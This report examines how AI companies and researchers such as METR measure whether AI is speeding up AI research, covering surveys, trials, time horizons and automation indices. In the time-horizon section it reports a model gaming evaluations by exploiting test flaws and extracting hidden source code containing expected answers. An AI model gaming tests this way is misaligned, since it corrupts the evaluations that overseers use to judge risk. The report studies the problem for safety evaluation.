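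A lot depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them every year. But if a method has to be tested on models close to the largest in existence, experiments grow along with the models, and the saving disappears. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had tried both assumptions in 2025 on data from four AI companies. With their basic model, they estimated that computing power and research labour were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated that the two were complements.

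OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November 2026 essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a reason to doubt that experiments always limit the pace of progress. Pachocki writes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If so, a model good at finding them could make progress without many more chips. He draws a comparison with mathematics, where OpenAI's models quite suddenly began solving problems that specialists had long thought about, and thinks a similar run of advances in training methods is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

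Data could be another limit, although Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data. Some of the limits might loosen over time, since more capable AI can earn more money to buy chips. That would be a feedback loop, but it is unclear how Anthropic would treat it, because the company lists compute among the causes other than automation.

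### Will the speed-up feed itself?

Anthropic wants its threshold to capture a doubling that is likely to lead to more acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues study a stricter version, which they call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI capabilities would keep improving faster and faster even if staff, chips and every other outside input stopped growing.

Whether AI progress speeds itself up is separate from whether its pace has doubled. A good coding tool might double the pace once and leave it steady at the new level. Progress could also start to speed itself up when it was only slightly faster than before.

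The model has two feedback loops. In one, the algorithms that researchers already have affect how quickly they find new ones. Past discoveries can help, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. This loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if a 1% improvement in technology raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the effect is well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of software and AI, by Erdil and others and by Eth and Davidson, which also find that this condition isn't met unless other feedback loops help.

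AI adds the other loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to discover better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together exceed 1:

(algorithms → discovery) + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → discovery) > 1

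In a made-up example, the loop without AI has a strength of 0.4. If algorithms that are 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable raise the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the AI loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate of algorithms declines over time. If the effect of capability on discovery rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and the growth rate would increase over time. A shortage of chips or data could later weaken that effect and end the acceleration.

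To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale maintained by the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% a point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain would make it about 4 times as productive.

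The estimate therefore suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but it isn't strong evidence. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have their own problems. The paper also finds ample evidence that the gain has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and the paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

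This estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding two months later that its threshold was met. Cunningham and colleagues hold staff and chips fixed, while Anthropic considers progress while both keep growing. Anthropic can also count acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen. But if the loop is as weak as the estimate suggests, Anthropic's prediction of even greater acceleration depends on the loop getting stronger or the other inputs continuing to grow.

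### Twice as fast on which scale?

Measuring a doubling in the pace of progress requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. Effective scaleup is such a scale, because every further 9x counts as another year of progress. But it measures what goes into a model, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities, which have no agreed unit.

The choice of scale can change the answer. In its essay, OpenAI argues for tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text in material kept out of its training (lower scores are better). On OpenAI's own codebase, log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics.

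The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between the two, but mostly through reasoning and other training that perplexity does not capture. Measured by perplexity, normal progress in 2024 was close to zero, so almost any later improvement would be more than five times as fast. A reasoning benchmark could instead show fast progress in 2024 that would be hard to exceed.

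The shape of OpenAI's graph is also in some doubt. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments during the period, which can affect the scores. thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the pattern is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but thinks possible. Pachocki himself acknowledges that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that floor, the curve will flatten even if each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, so a reader could mistake an acceleration for a slowdown.

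Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems will improve faster at the narrow skills used to optimise AI models than at the broader work that matters to the economy. A company could then see twice the usual progress on its research benchmarks but much less elsewhere. Anthropic's phrase "aggregate capabilities" suggests that the broader measure should count, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine it with the narrower one.

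### Did AI cause it?

Even a clear speed-up can have several causes. OpenAI's graph shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If he is right, OpenAI's progress in 2026, however fast, would probably not meet Anthropic's condition that automation be a substantial cause.

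Outsiders cannot easily check Pachocki's account. It deserves some scrutiny because reaching the Critical level could force OpenAI to halt development, which gives the company a commercial reason to prefer explanations other than automation. The account could still be right, since research begun years ago can pay off all at once.

The causes also interact, so none of them has a single correct share. At a hypothetical company, extra compute alone would raise the pace of progress from 1 to 1.4, and AI tools alone would raise it to 1.2. Together they raise it to 2, because AI researchers are more useful when they have chips for their experiments. AI accounts for 0.2 of the increase, or 20%, if an analyst adds it first, and 0.6, or 60%, if she adds it last. Both calculations are correct, but only the second clearly makes AI a "substantial" cause. The company would also not meet Anthropic's first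 baseline, since a pace of 2 is only about 1.4 times what it would have reached without AI.

Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires estimating what would have happened without it, rather than counting what AI does. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many researchers have observed that agents take the low-hanging fruit. Suppose a company makes 100 improvements in a year, and that 60 of them would take a person an hour each and the other 40 a week each. If AI makes the 60 easy ones, the company can truthfully report that AI made most of its improvements. But if a working week is 40 hours, AI has saved only 60 hours out of 1,660, which makes research about 4% faster.

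Counting AI's own discoveries could also understate its effect on the pace of progress, because AI might make only a few improvements by itself but help people choose much better experiments.

A company could get better evidence by having some research teams work without AI, though these teams would still benefit from code and ideas that AI had produced elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could publish without revealing much. The most useful would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company, the split of its research spending between people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. With these, outsiders could at least check whether a claimed cause was large enough to explain the speed-up.

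Anthropic's wording partly allows for the uncertainty by requiring only that a substantial role for automation be "plausible", which favours finding the threshold met when the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's framework requires the model to be "causing" the improvement and gives no standard of proof.

OpenAI has since proposed limits on capability, which avoid the question of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for the industry-wide thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November. Pachocki argues that such a measure would work regardless of how much of the development process AI had automated. Developers could apply a capability limit without choosing a baseline year or working out what caused the progress. But it would not show how quickly models were approaching the next limit, which the multipliers were meant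 to measure.

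## What do staff surveys and productivity trials show?

An AI company can estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers by surveying them or by running a trial that randomly assigns who uses AI for which work. Anthropic has published several staff surveys, and METR has run the most relevant trials. The surveys probably overstate the speedup, and the latest trial probably understates it.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

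Anthropic had 18 technical staff test Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks for over two hours. It recruited most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding agent. The staff estimated how much more productive the model made them and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher's job.

Anthropic would count the survey towards a rule-out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could do that job and the median productivity boost was below 3x. Up to eight of the 18 could have answered yes, but nobody thought the model had reached the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median boost was 100%, or twice the output. A few high estimates can raise the mean a lot in a group of 18, and here it was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, so the survey would not have counted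 towards a rule-out if Anthropic had used the mean.

Most participants would rather have lost access to the new model than to Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the software around the model contributed more to the uplift than the model did, which makes it harder to judge a single model by an uplift figure.

The survey mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6, because by then Anthropic's models had passed most of its automated tests of autonomy. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Five did not choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the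 five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 who thought it unlikely and one unknown.

A reader's comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes the productivity estimates from the same survey. They ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, which is lower than the mean for Opus 4.5, an older model. The newer model is unlikely to have helped people less, so the drop probably reflects who happened to answer.

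For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had the previous time, but it did not hold those discussions.

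The company also asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers, which gives extreme answers less influence than an ordinary average, was about 4x. METR (2026) describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Reported productivity | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Weight in the determination |
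|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | Median 2x, mean 3.2x | None thought it met the threshold | A new test alongside automated ones |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 1.3x to 8x, mean 2.5x | 15 thought it unlikely after follow-up, one unclear | The main evidence |
| Mythos Preview | 18 on replacement, 130 on productivity | Geometric mean about 4x | One yes, four at even odds after more work | Less than daily use of the model |
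| Mythos 5 | No figures published | "Well short" of doubling the pace of progress | Not close, in Anthropic's own judgement | Daily use, with unpublished internal measures |
| Opus 5 | No figures published | "Short" of doubling the pace of progress | Not close, in Anthropic's own judgement | Daily use, with partly published internal measures |

From Mythos 5 onwards, Anthropic described its findings mostly in words rather than numbers. Its internal measures combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use the models and what they produce, and Anthropic says competition makes it difficult to disclose them fully. In June it judged that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In July, for Opus 5, it dropped the word "well". Without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the new wording reflected a change in the results.

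### METR's trial of early 2025

METR's first trial is now mostly out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it is still the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks they intended to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took. Random assignment should have made the tasks with AI about as hard, on average, as those without it.

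Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use it, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. According to an account of the trial on Dubach's personal blog, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, before these developers widely used agents that can work alone for long stretches, so its results are weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 help. The developers were also working on projects they knew well, where an assistant may help less.

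The gap between perceived and actual speed will matter for longer because it affects how to interpret every survey. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measured results for the same people and the same quantity. The gap may have narrowed since, because developers may notice more easily when an agent saves a whole day than when an autocomplete tool saves five minutes, but nobody has repeated the comparison well enough to find out.

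### Why the follow-up did not settle the matter

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with a useful speed-up or with none.

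In February, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal and began changing the design. The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. The new trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which probably drove some people away.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

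This can change the results substantially. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and two of the kind just described. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the eight, the trial will show no time saving.

METR judged the other problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to record when developers used agents, because they would start an unrelated job while an agent worked. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the real speed-up for these developers. It notes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers are the most active users of AI, and they may resemble AI company staff most closely.

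### Extra work that matters less

Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate what AI contributes, because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but she would not have made one without AI, and the project hardly needs it.

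METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, in three different ways, how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

METR had expected an even larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of her week, her speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, but the website may add almost nothing to her research.

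METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

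In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% productivity gain. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of those tasks may have been very useful, such as an experiment that had always been too laborious to try, but a measure of speed does not separate them from less useful ones, such as building dashboards.

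Counting output instead of time does not avoid the problem. Suppose AI triples the code a company's developers write, but they release only 30% more software. The company could report three times the output by counting code, or 1.3 times by counting releases.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Anthropic drew its Opus 4.5 sample mostly from its heaviest Claude Code users, who know the tool best but are also likely to benefit more from it than their colleagues do, and may like it more. METR's larger survey had a related problem, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with unusual views on AI may have been more willing to answer.

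METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may do work that AI helps with less, but METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff know about the gap between how fast people feel they work with AI and how fast they actually work, and correct for it.

METR also examined seven respondents who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It was confident that two whose public results it could see had overstated the change, and it had doubts about two others. It thought a fifth had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It could not judge the remaining two. Similarly, after Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, several staff claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company investigated,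 each contribution turned out to be smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind.

The wording of a survey can push answers the other way, towards less risk. Anthropic told staff at the start of its questionnaire on Opus 4.6 that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both likely to nudge people towards lower answers. It had a similar concern about the follow-up conversations, because Anthropic held them only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no sign, however, that the company had pressed anyone hard.

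The same survey could therefore overstate how much a model helps people and understate how close it is to replacing them.

### What this evidence can establish about a job

Asking researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job is a reasonable way to test a threshold defined by that job, because they know what it involves, including the parts no benchmark covers. Participants in the Opus 4.5 survey observed that the model excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's grasp of the overall goal. The staff who assessed Mythos Preview listed weaknesses in areas such as managing ambiguous work for a week and understanding the organisation's priorities. Reports of specific failures are more convincing than a yes-or-no answer, because other people can check whether the next model still has them.

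But the answer options have to be fine enough to be useful. The lowest option in the Opus 4.6 survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40%, all would have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

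The productivity trials provide weaker evidence about replacement, because both compare a person using AI with the same person working alone. A developer could become ten times faster and still be needed if the model fails whenever she stops checking its work. A trial could also find little speed-up because the developer spends all her time checking work that was already good enough.

### Why neither settles an acceleration multiplier

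A threshold of doubling the pace of progress applies to the whole company, whereas surveys and trials measure individuals. If a project needs ten days of work from one person and then ten from another, and AI makes one of them seven times faster but doesn't help the other, their average speed-up is 4x. But the project takes about 11.4 days instead of 20, which makes it 1.75 times faster.

Shortages of computing power and diminishing returns to research reduce the effect further. Anthropic estimated that the 4x uplift its staff reported for Mythos Preview would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would require an uplift roughly ten times larger. It did not publish the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct it from the company's worked example, in which doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual. If that takes a 40x uplift, and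 returns diminish at a constant rate, a 4x uplift would make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast and speed up overall progress by about a quarter.

A Redwood Research essay draws a more alarming lesson from the same number, because its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the uplift really were 4x. On a straightforward reading, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI tools if each technical employee could work four hours in every hour, which would be an enormous gain. If staff instead meant that they finished AI-assisted tasks four times faster, and many of those tasks were building dashboards, the gain could be much smaller. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's experience, but this doesn't settle which meaning it had in mind.

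Time spent on tasks is an even less direct guide. METR's trials cover software maintenance, where developers can often test a change on an ordinary computer. AI researchers also have to choose which experiments to run on scarce chips, and a tool that improved those choices could speed up progress without saving anyone time. METR acknowledges that even a perfect measure of each researcher's added value would be a proxy. It would leave out research that AI does by itself and changes in how the company organises its work.

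Surveys and trials could still help to rule out that AI has doubled the company's progress. If a well-run study found that AI made researchers only 1.3 times as productive, a doubling would be unlikely unless agents were also doing a lot of research on their own. A high figure is harder to interpret, since it may reflect extra work of little value.

### A better study

METR advises AI companies to ask how much more valuable a person's work has become, rather than how much faster it goes. It suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be more detached than the people using the tools. For questions about replacement, METR suggests accepting any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%. It also recommends surveying more people, wording questions neutrally, and stating clearly how long participants had used the model.

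METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, its respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, and they forecast that the multiple would be 2.5 in March 2027. If METR asks them again then, it can compare their forecasts with their new estimates. The comparison cannot prove that either is right, but large inconsistencies would show that respondents were guessing. If several AI companies used the same questions, readers could compare answers across companies.

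Trials have to deal with people's reluctance to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which people might be more willing to complete. It could also set fixed tasks so that participants couldn't hold back the ones AI does best, but these would be less like their normal work. Or it could assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none. Participants would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

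An AI company has an advantage over METR here because it can assign work to its own employees. It could randomly choose some of its research staff to work without AI for a month, keep their projects and computing budgets comparable with everyone else's, and have senior researchers grade the results without knowing which group produced them. The grades would measure the value of the work, and nobody could drop out just because they preferred to use AI. Comparing the results with the same staff's earlier survey answers would show how far to trust later surveys. To relate these findings to the pace of progress, the company would also need to track measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, as METR recommends.

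The company would lose some research during that month. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the work takes much more effort without AI. Trials are therefore likely to be most expensive when a company is closest to the threshold.

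## Which measurements are used as early warnings?

Surveys and trials are slow and their results can be disputed, so developers and outside researchers also follow measurements that they can repeat for every new model or every few months. Some of these leading indicators measure what a model can do, and others measure how much of a company's work AI already does. Most have risen steeply since early 2025, but it is hard to tell from any of them how close a model is to Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold.

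### Tests of research engineering

The most direct approach is to test a model on tasks that AI researchers do. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning engineering problems, PaperBench tests whether a model can replicate published papers, and AI companies have similar test suites. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) classes such tests as leading indicators of AI's potential to do research, as distinct from how much research it does in practice.

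These tests saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings using the original data and code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the same pattern across the field, with tests meant to last for years saturating in months. Most of Anthropic's internal autonomy tests had saturated too, as METR observed when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. A test designed to detect full automation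 could also miss such a speedup.

Chan and colleagues point out that test scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is, because real research has vaguer goals, longer timescales and more coordination between projects than a test does. Some tests also draw on public code and papers, which may have been in a model's training data. Most tests cover software engineering and leave out the choice of what to investigate.

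Anthropic has tried to measure part of that missing skill by comparing a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person made. gentic.news reports that the best model had the better idea 51% of the time in November 2025, about even with the person, and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to a researcher's job than fixing code is, but it is easier than picking a good project. Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

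In another of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up code for training AI systems. Anthropic reports that the best speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in less than a year. Because the score has no fixed maximum, this test should take longer to saturate than one scored out of 100. But the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and a company that has spent years tuning its own training code will have much less for a model to improve. Even if the company got the full 52x speedup, it would apply only to the time spent running that code. If training runs took up 10 days of a 40-day project, the project would still take about 30 days.

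### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. To measure this, METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In one task, they took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was around three hours.

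A short time horizon can help rule out a risk. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This result was in line with the trend, and METR used it as part of its case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research.

That kind of argument became harder to make in 2026, when METR's best estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours. METR considers longer estimates unreliable with the tasks it has. Anthropic estimated that the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continued after METR tested Mythos Preview in March, the best models of December would have a horizon of 75 hours or more, nearly two working weeks, but METR could not confirm this with the tasks it was using in mid-2026.

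The test also ran into cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it treated these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if it counted them as failures, which is its usual practice (95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours)
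- 71 hours if it left them out (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

Counting an exploit as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task legitimately if the exploit had been unavailable. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding exploits left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider the estimate from any of these three methods robust.

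METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon was too uncertain to support this conclusion, so METR relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

No one has established how long a time horizon would be enough to replace a research staff. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint that Anthropic once used is well below what METR now measures, though the two use different tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, connects the horizon to a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In spring 2026, one of its forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included new models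 and a switch to the latest version of METR's series, so part of the shift came from a change in measurement.

### How much of the code AI writes

Chan and colleagues cite Google's parent company as saying that AI generated 50% of new code at Google as of early 2026. Anthropic says Claude's share of the company's merged code was more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because generated code may never be merged.

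AI's share of code can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose engineers write 100 lines a day and AI writes 25, or 20% of the total. If AI's output rises to 400 lines and the engineers still write 100, its share will reach 80%. The extra code might be for valuable experiments or for dashboards. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it will stop being informative as it nears that limit, even though people may still be choosing every experiment and reviewing every result. Review is already the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

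### Anthropic's index of research automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index that covers research as well as coding. It grades each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

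Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both stages could have the same bias. Anthropic could check this with fairly little work by having people regrade a random sample of the categories without seeing Claude's answers.

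Every AL4 task still has a human supervisor, so the index could reach 100% while Anthropic still needed all its researchers to supervise. A reading of 26% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to replacing its research staff. The job-level part of Anthropic's threshold requires a system that can do without those researchers, which is closer to AL5.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, because a task counts toward the "leads" figure only once it reaches AL4. If a quarter of the tasks were just short of that level in February, a modest improvement in the models could have raised them all to AL4 by August. The average level of automation would then have risen by only about a quarter of a level.

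### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so it tracks how capable models are becoming rather than how companies build them. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

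Whether progress on this index has doubled depends on the baseline. If Anthropic used the index for its acceleration threshold and took 14 points a year as the normal rate, a doubling would mean about 28 points a year, and the best models were improving far more slowly than that. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Measured against the earlier rate, progress had almost doubled by the end of 2025, when Claude was leading hardly any of Anthropic's research. Something other than automation must have caused most of that speed-up, which is why Anthropic's threshold includes a condition about causes.

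| Indicator | Measured by | Earlier value | Latest value | Distance from a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice of next research step | Anthropic | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Unknown; covers one step at a time |
| Speed-up of training code | Anthropic | About 3x | About 52x, within a year | Unknown; depends on the original code |
| 50% time horizon | METR | About 3 hours (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | No agreed horizon for replacing researchers |
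| Share of code written by AI | Google | Not comparable | 50% (early 2026) | Even 100% would not be enough |
| Share of merged code written by AI | Anthropic | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Even 100% would not be enough |
| Research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Replacing staff is closer to AL5, now at zero |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | Epoch AI | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | About half the pace of a doubling, on a 14-point baseline |

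### Steep inputs and steady progress

Measures of AI's part in the work have risen sharply, while the capabilities index has stayed on trend. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, and it reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's computing power had also grown substantially. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

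OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Writers disagree about whether the success rates are rising. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) describes them as flat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes them as generally rising in several categories between January and July. Small gains could fit either description, particularly when compared with the huge rise in the use of agents.

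The charts would be hard to interpret even if everyone agreed on their slope. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that they leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Staff also choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat, and if they learn which tasks agents do well, it can rise without any improvement in the models. Tasks also count as successes when people helped, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If 60% of tasks in that range succeeded, for example, agents would have finished fewer than 30% unaided.

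OpenAI warns that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with" the company's usage figures (Gear Live, 2026).

Several things could explain why the pace of progress has held steady while automation has grown quickly. Much of the extra output may be of little value, or slower parts of the job, such as code review, may be holding back the rest. A more worrying possibility is that discoveries are getting harder to make, and that companies now depend on AI just to maintain the old pace.

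The index may also have stayed steady because it takes months to turn a research idea into a released model. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it only between February and August, so the models released by September must have relied largely on earlier work. The steady index is therefore good evidence that AI had not doubled the pace of progress in released models by then, but much weaker evidence about models still in development. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale, since OpenAI's perplexity curve steepened in 2026.

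If automation doubles the pace from 14 to 28 points a year, the Epoch index should show it fairly soon after the models come out. After half a year, the best score would be about 7 points above the old trend. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 2 points above the 14-point-a-year trend from GPT-5, a gap small enough to be ordinary variation between models.

### Proposals for a standard set

No single series can settle this, so Chan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at the research centre GovAI, propose a set of 14. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from daily operations, and four from facts about the organisation, such as the number of researchers it employs. The set includes the familiar capability tests, but also some measures that companies rarely publish:

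- how people, AI systems, and mixed teams compare on the same research tasks
- how researchers divide their time, recorded by software
- how often AI-generated code and analyses turn out to have defects, at each level of human review
- which actions AI systems may take without approval
- what share of research spending goes on computing power

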